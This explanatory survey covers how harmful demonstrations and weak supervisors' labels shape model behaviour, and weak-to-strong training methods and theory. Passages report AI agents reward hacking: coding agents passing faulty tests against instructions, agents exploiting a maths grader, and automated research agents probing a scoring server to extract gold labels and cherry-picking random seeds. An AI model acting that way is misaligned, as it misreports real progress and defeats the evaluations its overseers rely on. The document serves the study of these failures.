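Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested whether reading bad advice is enough to make a model misaligned or whether the model has to see the advice as an example to follow. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight reckless answers about either personal finance or extreme sports. The answers appeared as an assistant's replies to questions in one version and as text in documents for the model to consult in the other. The model then answered 64 other questions, and a second model judged whether each answer was coherent and clearly misaligned. The researchers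 repeated the test with ten different sets of answers for each topic.

The bad answers led to misaligned replies more often as demonstrations than as documents, by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports. The documents led to misaligned replies less than 1% of the time. Some of the 64 questions touched on money or physical risk, so the researchers also looked at 35 that did not. On these, demonstrations of financial advice still led to misaligned replies 28.6% of the time, against 1.1% for documents. People who judged a sample of replies without knowing which version had produced them found a similar gap.

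The effect depends heavily on the model. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap of 10.9 points for finance, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen 3.5 showed none. In Gemini, the effect was strongest with two to eight examples and then weakened because the model refused more often in longer prompts. With flipped labels, by contrast, more demonstrations usually lead to more copying. A long series of harmful answers may make the pattern easier for a safety-trained model to recognize.

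When the prompt described the bad answers as negative examples, the model did not generalize from them. In a separate test, with prompts designed to make the model follow the bad answers, 40% to 56% of replies were misaligned. A system message that marked the material as untrusted evidence reduced this to zero out of 105 replies in each of four conditions. A supervisor who knows that some examples are bad can tell the model so, and this may therefore work better here than it did with flipped labels, where Kossen and colleagues found that an explanation helped only when there were few demonstrations.

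Examples can make a model less aligned even when they contain nothing harmful. Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 true and innocuous biographical facts about a notorious historical figure, written as questions and answers. After about ten facts, the model began to identify as that person. Its average alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. On a broader set of 38 questions, it fell less, from about 91 to 74. The change followed the S-shaped curve that Bigelow and colleagues had fitted to flipped labels.

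Three other sets of facts, about German cities, Israeli dishes and birds, produced essentially no change in persona, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest this is because those facts don't point to a single well-known character. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the biographical facts and tried to undo the change by putting ordinary assistant answers in the prompt. The answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment when the model had been fine-tuned for two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five passes.

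### Cheating that spreads between agents

The largest experiments on bad examples concern AI agents, which use tools, act over several steps and can read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Their instructions were not to tailor the code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

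When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted submission in which a teammate had cheated, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The contrast between 7% and 94% overstates the effect of the example itself. The team instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and this sentence alone raised cheating among single agents to 44%. The agents that saw a cheat may also have been working on problems where cheating was easier. A later experiment is cleaner because Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats appeared in the record:

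| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example produced most of the increase in cheating, whereas flipped labels usually take several examples to have an effect. One example may have such a strong effect because it shows both that cheating is tolerated and how to do it. Vaid's results support both explanations. When the record contained neither the labels nor the sentence about acceptance, 54 of 84 agents still cheated after seeing a teammate do so. Approval raised the rate, and a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered it from 96% to 68%. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, yet 34% of the agents that then saw one also cheated.

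In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so the agents picked up the strategy rather than copying the text. The strategy could also carry over to a new task. When agents were given a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat in the first record cheated, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. Many of the agents that had seen a cheat presumably also had their own earlier cheat in the conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%.

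Correct information worked best against cheating before the cheat had gained approval. After a warning in the team chat named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no acceptance labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the networks' second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

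Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's tests, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. But an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, was the most susceptible in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026). As in the Codex test, each model saw programs written for other tasks before writing its own. The programs came from agents that had learned in training to pass tests without solving the problem. After seeing ten programs from one such agent, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in under 1%. With programs from a second agent, which cheated in a different way, no model cheated in more than 28% of its submissions.

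Most of the smaller open models rarely copied the cheats, possibly because they could not. GPT-5.5 is a strong model, so inability probably doesn't explain its low rate. This kind of copying may require some capability, but among capable models, differences in training seem to matter more than size.

Cheating can also spread without a planted example. Google DeepMind gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on, and one agent found a way to exploit the grader. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that the exploit spread in 27 minutes. 14% of the agents cheated, although their instructions forbade it, and about a quarter reported the cheating.

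### More evidence in each example

A long demonstration can give a model much more evidence about the kind of text it should continue than a single label can. In the earlier example of a Bayesian learner, each flipped label multiplied the odds of the reversed task by 19. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens, and each is 1.05 times as likely to come from a careless programmer as from a careful one. The whole solution then multiplies the odds of a careless author by $1.05^{100}$, or about 130, and three such solutions multiply them by more than two million. This could explain why three buggy programs were enough to make Codex's code worse.

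The maths demonstrations fit this account less well, because four or five faulty ones did little harm. Perhaps the errors were too artificial. Off-by-one mistakes are common in public code, but few people write solutions with every plus sign changed to a minus, so a model has no familiar kind of author to imitate. Berczi and colleagues' unsuccessful datasets also fit this explanation, since facts about birds or dishes don't suggest any particular speaker.

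Correcting a long demonstration is also harder than undoing a label swap. A buggy program has no opposite, so a model that recognizes the bug must still work out a correct solution to the next problem. Checking each demonstration for errors would not be enough to prevent harm, because Berczi and colleagues used only true facts, and every edited sentence in Qiu and colleagues' prompts had the right label.

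## Fine-tuning a strong model on a weaker model's labels

A model can largely ignore the labels in a prompt, but fine-tuning adjusts its weights to reproduce the training labels more closely. If those labels come from a weaker model, a strong model that learned them perfectly would be exactly as good as the weaker one. In December 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI reported that strong models fine-tuned this way almost always outperform the weaker models that labeled their data.

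### Supervisor, student and ceiling

Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, the weak supervisor, on gold labels. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the strong student, on the supervisor's labels for new examples. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on gold labels. Its score, the ceiling, estimates how well the student could do with a supervisor that made no mistakes. All were base models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

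The experiment covered three kinds of task. For the first, the researchers turned 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, science questions and sentiment, into balanced two-class problems. The weak labels for these datasets were probabilities, so the student could learn how sure the supervisor was of each label. The second task was to find the best first move in a chess puzzle, and supervisor and student each trained on 50,000 puzzles. The third was reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. Developers use such predictions to train assistants like ChatGPT, so this task is the closest of the three to real supervision.

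The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

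PGR also counts anything the student could do before training, and the effect can be large. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) tested a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen supervisor that scored 52.6% across five sets of multiple-choice questions. A 14-billion-parameter student scored 79.4% with no fine-tuning and 87.0% after training on gold labels. By the formula above, the untrained student already has a PGR of 0.78. The paper therefore reports "recovery", which starts from the untrained student's score instead of the supervisor's.

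### Results on language, chess and reward modelling

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every combination of task and model size that Burns and colleagues tried, but the gain varied widely.

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | above 20% at the widest gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | recovers more |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the two models are close in size | recovers less |
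| Reward modelling | usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | little change |

In the paper's best-known result, GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the gap on language tasks when its supervisor is about as good as GPT-2. With the smallest supervisor, the median recovery is only about 25%.

In chess, fine-tuning on labels from very weak supervisors made some students worse than the same models without fine-tuning, even though they still outperformed their supervisors and so had positive PGR. Burns and colleagues reduced the gap at each step by having the smallest model supervise a slightly larger one, which then supervised the next, with two intermediate models before the final student. This raised PGR in chess, most of all for the largest students, but it helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

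In reward modelling, an extra round of training on the text of the conversations, without preference labels, raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. The gain was this large even when the ceiling model had the same extra training. The researchers think this training made the task more prominent in the model's internal representations, so the model had less to learn from the weak labels.

### Which errors the student repeats

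A student can beat its supervisor and still repeat many of its errors. Burns and colleagues measured this by counting how often the two models gave the same answer on test examples. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 two-class items, and the student agrees with it on 63 of those and on 12 of the other 30. The student is right on the 18 items where it disagrees with a wrong label, so it gets 81 items right in total while repeating 12 of the supervisor's 30 errors.

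| | Student agrees | Student disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right (70 items) | 63, student right | 7, student wrong |
| Supervisor wrong (30 items) | 12, student wrong | 18, student right |

The student is right on 63 + 18 = 81 items and agrees with the supervisor on 63 + 12 = 75. It beats the supervisor because it corrects 18 errors and gets only 7 of the supervisor's right answers wrong. It also repeats 12 errors. Even without that count, we could tell that it repeats at least five, because it agrees with the supervisor on 75 items and the supervisor is right on only 70.

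Burns and colleagues saw this pattern on all three tasks and at every model size. With plain fine-tuning, the student's agreement with the supervisor was consistently high, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Two models can both fail on a hard question without either having learned from the other, so a shared error is not always a sign of imitation. A student trained on gold labels would also share some of the supervisor's errors, and its rate of shared errors is the natural baseline for judging how many more the weak labels caused.

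For two-class tasks, the share of errors that the student repeats follows from three figures. If $s$ is the supervisor's accuracy, $A$ the student's accuracy and $G$ their agreement, that share is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{G-A}{2(1-s)}.$$

In the example this gives $0.5-0.06/0.6=0.4$, as expected. A student therefore corrects more than half of its supervisor's errors only if its agreement with the supervisor is lower than its own accuracy. Burns and colleagues report agreement that low in only a handful of settings, all with a modified training method, so the imaginary student in the table corrects a larger share of its supervisor's errors than most of their students did.

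Li and Cai prove that a similar balance holds for simple linear students trained to minimize squared error. The student's gain over its supervisor equals the part of the supervisor's error that the student cannot represent, minus the error that the student would make even with gold labels. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest errors. A developer therefore can't predict how good the student will be from the supervisor's accuracy alone.

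### Accuracy that peaks and then falls

Students also copied the weaker model more as training went on. Accuracy usually rose throughout training when the gap between the two models was small, but with a large gap it often rose at first and began to fall well before the student had seen all the training data once.

The fall comes before any example has repeated, so ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes particular training examples, can't explain it. The student must be learning something general about how its supervisor answers, including its mistakes. Early in training, the student mostly learns from the labels what the task is, and it can apply what it already knows. With more training, it also learns where the supervisor's answers differ from its own.

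To measure how much performance is lost by stopping training at the wrong point, Burns and colleagues used gold labels, which a real developer in this position would not have, to choose the best one. On language tasks, this gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels peaked. In reward modelling, the gain was about 5 points.

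Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, derived the same rise and fall mathematically for a small image network with an even simpler supervisor. When data is plentiful, their student corrects its supervisor's labels early in training, but further training can undo some of the benefit. Other theories also give the student some advantage that stops it from fitting its supervisor completely, such as early stopping or stronger regularization (a penalty that keeps the model simple). *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) removes all of these advantages and gives student and supervisor the same capacity. The student still can't reproduce its supervisor exactly, because the limited number of labelled examples doesn't provide enough information.

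A developer with no gold labels can't see when accuracy has peaked. For linear students, Li and Cai prove that unlabelled data can't substitute for gold labels. They construct two situations in which everything the developer can observe is identical, but training on the same supervisor's labels raises the error by 1 in one and lowers it by 3 in the other. A limited number of gold labels is enough to tell such cases apart.

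### Larger students copy fewer errors

On all three tasks, larger students agreed less with the supervisor than smaller ones did, especially on items where the supervisor was wrong. Burns and colleagues had expected larger students to imitate better, since they have more capacity to fit whatever the labels contain.

This is consistent with the finding that accuracy falls during training when the capability gap is large. A large student starts out more accurate, so it has more accuracy to lose as it learns to imitate its supervisor. It can lose some and still end up making fewer of the supervisor's errors than a small student does.

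The trend is also the reverse of what Jerry Wei, Yifeng Lu and colleagues found in 2023 for flipped labels in prompts, which larger models copied more. The kind of error probably explains much of the difference. Flipped labels follow one simple rule, while a small model's mistakes are a minority of its labels and have no simple pattern that a larger model would easily learn. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting smaller models' errors, at least with limited data, and their tests with synthetic errors support the idea that easily imitated errors do more harm.

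Even a student that repeats errors may have learned the right distinction internally. Burns and colleagues tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's final internal state. On a subset of the language datasets, probes trained with gold labels reached 72% accuracy on the base model without fine-tuning, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on gold labels. Fine-tuning the model on weak labels before training the probes on gold ones raised their accuracy to 78%, so training on partly wrong labels had made the correct answers easier to read out. The probes were also noticeably more accurate than the weakly supervised student's own answers. Halawi and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments with prompts. When the demonstrations were wrong, the middle layers of GPT-J were more accurate than its final answers.

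### The confidence loss

During training, the loss measures how far the model's predictions are from their targets. With plain fine-tuning, the only target is the weak label. The auxiliary confidence loss of Burns and colleagues adds the student's own answer as another target:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x),f_w(x)\big)+\alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x),\hat f_t(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the student's probability for one of the two classes, $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's, and CE is cross-entropy, which measures how badly a prediction fits its target. $\hat f_t(x)$ is 1 if the student's prediction is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student therefore starts by learning the task from the supervisor's labels, and its own predictions influence training only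 later.

The two terms together have the same effect as a single target that mixes the supervisor's answer with the student's rounded one. Suppose the supervisor gives a film review a probability of 0.8 of being positive, while the student gives it 0.3, which rounds to 0. Training on the supervisor's answer alone would pull the student towards 0.8. With $\alpha=0.5$ the target is 0.4, so the pull is much weaker. With $\alpha=0.75$ the target is 0.2, so training makes the student more confident that the review is negative. Where the two models agree, the student becomes more confident in the shared answer.

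With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students agreed less with their supervisors, mainly because they repeated fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. The advantage of stopping training at the ideal moment also shrank, from 15 percentage points to about 5, as expected if the loss keeps the student from learning its supervisor's errors late in training.

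The confidence loss rewards confident predictions whether or not they are correct, so it reinforces the student's errors along with its knowledge. When the student was not much larger than the supervisor, it did slightly worse with the confidence loss than without it. The loss also failed on some datasets where larger models do worse even with gold labels. Because Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that half of each batch counts as positive, using the method requires knowing roughly how common each class is, and it is practical only for tasks with few classes.

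The research group EleutherAI later tested open models, using a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to supervise an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 21 language datasets. The student consistently did better than its supervisor, but most attempts to improve on plain fine-tuning failed. Only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of a consistent benefit.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) reports that the confidence loss helped on one task and hurt on another with the same models, a GPT-2 supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student. On science questions, the loss raised PGR from 46% to 61%. On yes-or-no questions about short passages, it lowered PGR from 4% to −11%, so the student ended up worse than its supervisor. Without the loss, the student was right on 65.9% of these questions, barely better than the supervisor's 64.9%, so there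 was little to gain from reinforcing its own predictions. With a supervisor that was right 79% of the time, the loss raised PGR on the same questions from 18% to 33%.

### Choosing which weak labels to use

A developer can also try to filter wrong labels out of the training data. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of labels in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when around 60% of the labels were correct, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. One likely reason is that their weak labels on language tasks were probabilities, which already reflected the supervisor's confidence in each label.

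Filtering worked better on mathematics problems, where the supervisor writes out a solution. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025, *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*) had the supervisor solve each problem ten times and kept the problems on which most of its answers agreed. Stricter filters gave more accurate labels, but past a certain point the student got worse. The filter had removed hard problems, lowering the average difficulty from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. The share of counting and probability questions also fell, from 10.8% to 4.3%.

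To recover the hard problems, Shi and colleagues trained the student on the filtered set, had it answer the discarded questions, and kept the answers it gave consistently. They then trained the original strong model on the filtered set and these answers. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model supervised a 70-billion-parameter one. PGR was 7% with plain fine-tuning, 99% after filtering, and 121% with the discarded questions restored.

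These percentages exaggerate the improvement, because the supervisor and the ceiling were only about 5.6 points apart. The student's accuracy went from 75.2% to 80.3% and then 81.5%. On the harder MATH benchmark, with 500 test questions, the published PGRs imply that the final stage gained four correct answers for the Llama student and three for a DeepSeek one. That could easily be chance, so the evidence for filtering is much stronger than the evidence for restoring the discarded questions. A PGR above 100% means that the model could do better than the ceiling, which was one particular round of training on gold labels, not that weak labels are better than the truth.

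Lang and colleagues trained the student to predict whether it could answer a question correctly, using questions with gold labels from ARC, a separate dataset of science questions. When they then trained it on the new task, they used the student's own answer as the label wherever the predicted probability that it was correct was above 0.8. Otherwise they used the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. On the yes-or-no questions where the confidence loss had failed, this selective method reached a PGR of 15%, and it beat every other method on all three datasets tested.

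Part of that gain comes from the additional gold labels. As a check, Lang and colleagues trained a student on the ARC data without using the predictions to choose labels. With the better of their two supervisors, this accounted for about three quarters of the improvement over plain fine-tuning on science questions, two thirds on the yes-or-no questions and a third on the remaining dataset. The student's ability to predict which questions it would answer correctly also transferred less widely than the paper suggests. After training on ARC, it scored 48% at ranking school mathematics problems it could answer above those it could not, where chance is 50%.

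Uzunoğlu and colleagues judge each label by the supervisor's internal state instead of its stated confidence. They train a small network, called a trust function, to predict from the supervisor's last hidden state whether its answer is correct. Training this network also requires gold labels, but they can come from a different dataset with the same format. The developer then trains the student only on the labels with the highest trust scores.

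On multiple-choice questions, students trained on weak labels selected by a trust function were statistically indistinguishable from students trained on gold labels in five of eight pairings, better in one and worse in two. In chess, the results depended on the model family. A 13-billion-parameter OLMo student solved 41.5% of puzzles, compared with 54.5% when trained on gold labels. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen student solved 44.1%, compared with 39.9% when trained on gold labels for randomly chosen puzzles. With gold labels for the puzzles the trust function had selected, it solved 43.6%, so the choice of puzzles explains nearly all of the Qwen student's advantage over training on random puzzles. The trust scores carried over poorly to tasks with a different answer format.

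The same chess experiment shows that a student can correct its supervisor's errors without any filtering of the labels. The Qwen supervisor solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles, so the great majority of the labels it produced for training were presumably wrong, yet the 14-billion-parameter student trained on them solved 38.1%. Every model scored zero on this test before training, which suggests that much of what the student learned was the form of the answer. Randomly labelled demonstrations in a prompt can also help by showing the model that form.

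### Claude agents search for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues described an Anthropic project in which nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train strong models on weak labels. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a base model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Burns and colleagues had recovered only about a tenth of the gap on this kind of task.

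Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, including plain fine-tuning and training on confident labels, and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent started from a different vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data, and shared its results and code with the others. Agents without separate starting points soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress.

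The agents had an important advantage in this comparison because they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them on the test data. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, the data that researchers use to choose between methods. Some of the 0.97 may therefore come from choosing methods that happened to score well on those questions.

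Performance on other tasks is a better test of the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method, with retuned settings, reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging computer code, about twice the human result on code. The next-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but worsened results on code. It relied on the student's untrained judgments, which were much less reliable for code.

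### A method that estimates the supervisor's error rate

One of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 0.78, treats each weak label as evidence to weigh. Before any training, the strong base model judges each pair of replies under several differently worded prompts and in both orders. Together these judgments give a prior probability that each reply is the better one. The method also estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of items, based on how confident it is, how stable the base model's judgment is and whether the two agree. Bayes' rule then combines the two sources:

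$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{weak label})\propto P(\text{weak label}\mid\text{answer})\times P(\text{answer}).$$

Suppose the base model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better than reply B, but the supervisor labels B as better. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time on items like this, the probability that A is better falls to 0.07/0.34, or about 21%, so B is now the more likely choice. If the supervisor is right only 60% of the time, the probability is 0.28/0.46, or about 61%, so A is still more likely to be better. If the supervisor guesses at random, the probability stays at 70%.

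The student then trains on these probabilities instead of the raw labels. Its predictions should be better than the base model's, so the method uses them to re-estimate the supervisor's error rates, recomputes the probabilities and repeats the cycle. This procedure, called expectation-maximization, runs for two rounds. Unlike the confidence loss, which gives the student's predictions the same weight on every item, this method gives them more weight where the supervisor seems unreliable.

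Without gold labels, the method has to infer the error rates from how the two models' answers relate to each other. An error that both models make therefore looks like a correct answer they agree on. Li and Cai prove the corresponding limit for a group of weak supervisors, whose disagreements can be used to find how their errors differ but not the error they share.

The agents also found simpler methods. One trained the student first on the half of the labels that the supervisor was most confident about, then on all of them with smaller steps, and reached 0.68.

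### Production training and reward hacking

Anthropic then tried the error-rate method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system and data about which chat replies people find helpful. The improvement of 0.5 points was within the noise. According to Wen and colleagues, the base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that making the model choose A or B in a single token was too crude a way to elicit those preferences, and that letting it reason first might work better. The error-rate method had scored 0.78 earlier, so this result doesn't show how the method that scored 0.97 would do at that scale, although Anthropic describes the trial as a test of the agents' most effective method.

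The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. In the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and told the student to choose it, which made the supervisor unnecessary. In the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also identified which programs came from the same AI model and which models wrote correct code more often. Some agents tried many random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that determine details such as the order of training examples, and kept the result that happened to score best.

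Agents extracted gold labels from the scoring server by changing their answer to one test question at a time and checking whether the score went up. They used this to find the answers to the five questions they were least sure about. A strict limit on submissions would have prevented this, but Wen and colleagues found that limits had an effect only when they were very low, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

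Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that relied on such tricks, so the reported scores exclude them. In a follow-up in August 2026, Anthropic applied automated researchers to ten alignment failures and tested their methods on benchmarks the agents had not seen. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the safety gap, while human researchers closed 20%. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had used.

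## Which supervisor errors a strong model copies

Larger models copy flipped labels in a prompt more readily than smaller ones do, yet when models are fine-tuned on a weak supervisor's labels, the larger ones repeat fewer of its errors. These experiments differ in the type of error, but also in the share of labels that are wrong and in whether the labels change the model's weights.

When every label in a two-class task is wrong, a model can match the labels only by working out the right answer and reversing it. If it reverses its answers perfectly, a model that would get 70% of the items right with gold labels will match about 70% of the flipped labels, and one that would get 95% right will match about 95%. Copying flipped labels therefore takes skill at the task. Copying a weak model's mistakes requires predicting where that model goes wrong, which even a student that is excellent at the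 task may be unable to do.

To find out which difference matters, an experimenter would give models of several sizes the same number of labels for the same task and vary one thing at a time: how many labels are wrong, whether the errors follow a rule, and whether the labels go into the prompt or the training data. Burns and colleagues tested several parts of this design.

### The same error rate with different errors

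The simplest of these tests used linear probes trained on one model's internal representation of science questions. Each supervisor received only some of the representation's features. Its student received those and more, so it could reproduce all the supervisor's answers by ignoring the extra features. The supervisors trained on 10,000 questions and labeled another 13,000 for the students.

The students hardly improved on these supervisors and agreed with their labels far more often than the labels were correct. Burns and colleagues then replaced the supervisors' errors with random flips at the same rate, and the students became much more accurate than their labels. In a third version, they added random flips to one original supervisor's labels. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips were added, so it had copied the systematic errors but not the random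 ones.

Random errors cancel out because they are spread evenly across all kinds of questions. If 30% of the labels are wrong at random, about 70% of the labels in any large group of similar questions are still right. But if the wrong labels all fall in one recognizable group, most of the labels in that group are wrong.

Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned language models on six sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different errors. One set came from a real weak model. For each of the others, they started with gold labels and flipped the labels of random items, the longest items, the shortest items, the items a strong model was least confident about, or the items it most confidently got right. The share of the performance gap that students recovered varied widely between the sets. Students learned errors on the longest items much faster than they learned a weak model's errors,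 while with random errors their accuracy often improved throughout training. Students can therefore copy wrong labels even when most labels are right.

The cleanest test kept the same weak labels but added a sentence to every question giving the supervisor's answer, so the student could match its training labels just by reading that sentence. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss it was 0.046, compared with about 0.8. The labels' error rate was the same, so the difference came from how easily the student could predict the supervisor's answer.

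A supervisor's opinion rarely appears in the question like this, but a model trained on human writing may be able to predict what a person would say. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that their main results may be too optimistic about human supervision. They also made the supervisor harder to imitate by adding random noise to the weak labels. Students then imitated it less, especially early in training, but became no more accurate.

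### The same weak labels in a prompt

Burns and colleagues also put weak labels into prompts, with five demonstrations for each of seven language tasks. Small students did poorly, but the largest matched or beat students of the same size given plain fine-tuning on weak labels. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss still generally did better than either. Larger models therefore do better with this kind of label whether it is in the prompt or the training data, which suggests that updating the weights is not the main reason for the opposite size trends.

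The evidence is limited because five labels from a supervisor that is right 70% of the time contain only one or two errors on average. The study also reports the prompted models' accuracy rather than how many of the supervisor's errors they repeated. According to the study, many of these tasks probably appeared in pretraining in some form, which would help prompting more than fine-tuning.

Larger models probably also copy a complete flip more closely when they are trained on it. Swapping the two labels only reverses the sign of every weight in a linear probe, so the probe learns flipped labels exactly as well as gold ones. A better representation therefore makes the probe more accurate when it is trained on gold labels and less accurate when it is trained on flipped ones. In the puzzle experiment described earlier, fine-tuning also taught a model to swap "yes" and "no" better than prompting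 did.

The type of error therefore probably explains most of the contrast between the two size trends. To test this, one experiment could fine-tune models of several sizes on fully flipped labels, and another could prompt them with demonstrations in which only the long reviews have wrong labels. If the explanation is right, each type of error should produce the same size trend in the prompt as in training.

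The prompt and the training set would also need to contain the same number of labels. Scattered errors can cancel out over 13,000 training examples but are unlikely to in a prompt with 32. This may be why random labels in prompts tend to harm larger models more, even though larger students cope well with errors in training data.

### Why disagreement can measure the gain

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves that, under its assumptions, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the amount by which the student disagrees with the supervisor's labels. The result covers tasks where the answer is a number and the error is the squared difference from the truth.

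Let $w$ be the weak labels, $g$ the true values and $f$ the student's predictions after training, with $E$ for the average over inputs. Training selects the $f$ that minimizes $E[(w-f)^2]$ from the set of functions the student can express. Geometrically, $f$ is the projection of $w$ onto that set, which is the point in the set nearest to $w$.

The proof assumes that the set contains the truth and is convex, which means that a blend of any two functions in the set is also in the set. The student could therefore move a small fraction $\lambda$ of the way from $f$ towards $g$. Since $f$ is already the nearest point to $w$, this can't bring it any closer:

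$$E\big[(w-f-\lambda(g-f))^2\big]\ \ge\ E\big[(w-f)^2\big].$$

Expanding the left side and cancelling gives $\lambda E[(g-f)^2]\ge 2E[(w-f)(g-f)]$. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, so does the left side, which means that $E[(w-f)(g-f)]$ cannot be positive. In a drawing, the angle at $f$ between the lines to $w$ and $g$ would be at least a right angle. The supervisor's error is

$$E[(w-g)^2]=E[(w-f)^2]+E[(f-g)^2]-2E[(w-f)(g-f)],$$

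and the last term can only add to it. Therefore

$$E[(f-g)^2]\ \le\ E[(w-g)^2]-E[(w-f)^2].$$

Suppose two films each deserve three stars, but a student can't tell them apart and must give both the same score. If the supervisor gives them five and three stars, the student's best fit is four for each. The supervisor's average squared error is 2, the student's is 1, and the average squared difference between their scores is also 1. If the supervisor gives both films five stars, the student does the same and is no more accurate than the supervisor.

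This example shows that the student in this result improves only because it can't express the supervisor's errors. The same is true of Li and Cai's balance for linear students, described earlier. A student that can express everything its supervisor can will copy it exactly if it has enough data and trains to the end, as the probes nearly did. A linear student will also copy a complete flip, because if it can express the truth, it can express the truth with its sign reversed. The theorem doesn't show whether larger models disagree with their supervisors more or less.

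Each assumption is necessary. The first is that the student can express the truth. Suppose the two films deserve one and five stars and the supervisor scores both correctly, but the student must give them the same score. It gives both three, and all of its disagreement with the supervisor is error. Convexity is also needed. Suppose a student can award only one star or five. If a film deserves one star and the supervisor gives it 3.5, the nearest permitted score is five, so the student's squared error is 16, compared with the supervisor's 6.25.

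Charikar and colleagues also proved a version for students that can only approximate the truth and see a limited number of labels, which adds error terms that shrink slowly. One falls with the fourth root of the number of labels, so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many labels. Convexity holds if a developer trains only a model's last linear layer, but may not hold if training changes the whole network. The theorem also doesn't cover classification, the usual task in experiments on wrong labels. Charikar and colleagues note that the type of disagreement may matter in classification, as the synthetic errors of Burns and colleagues suggest.

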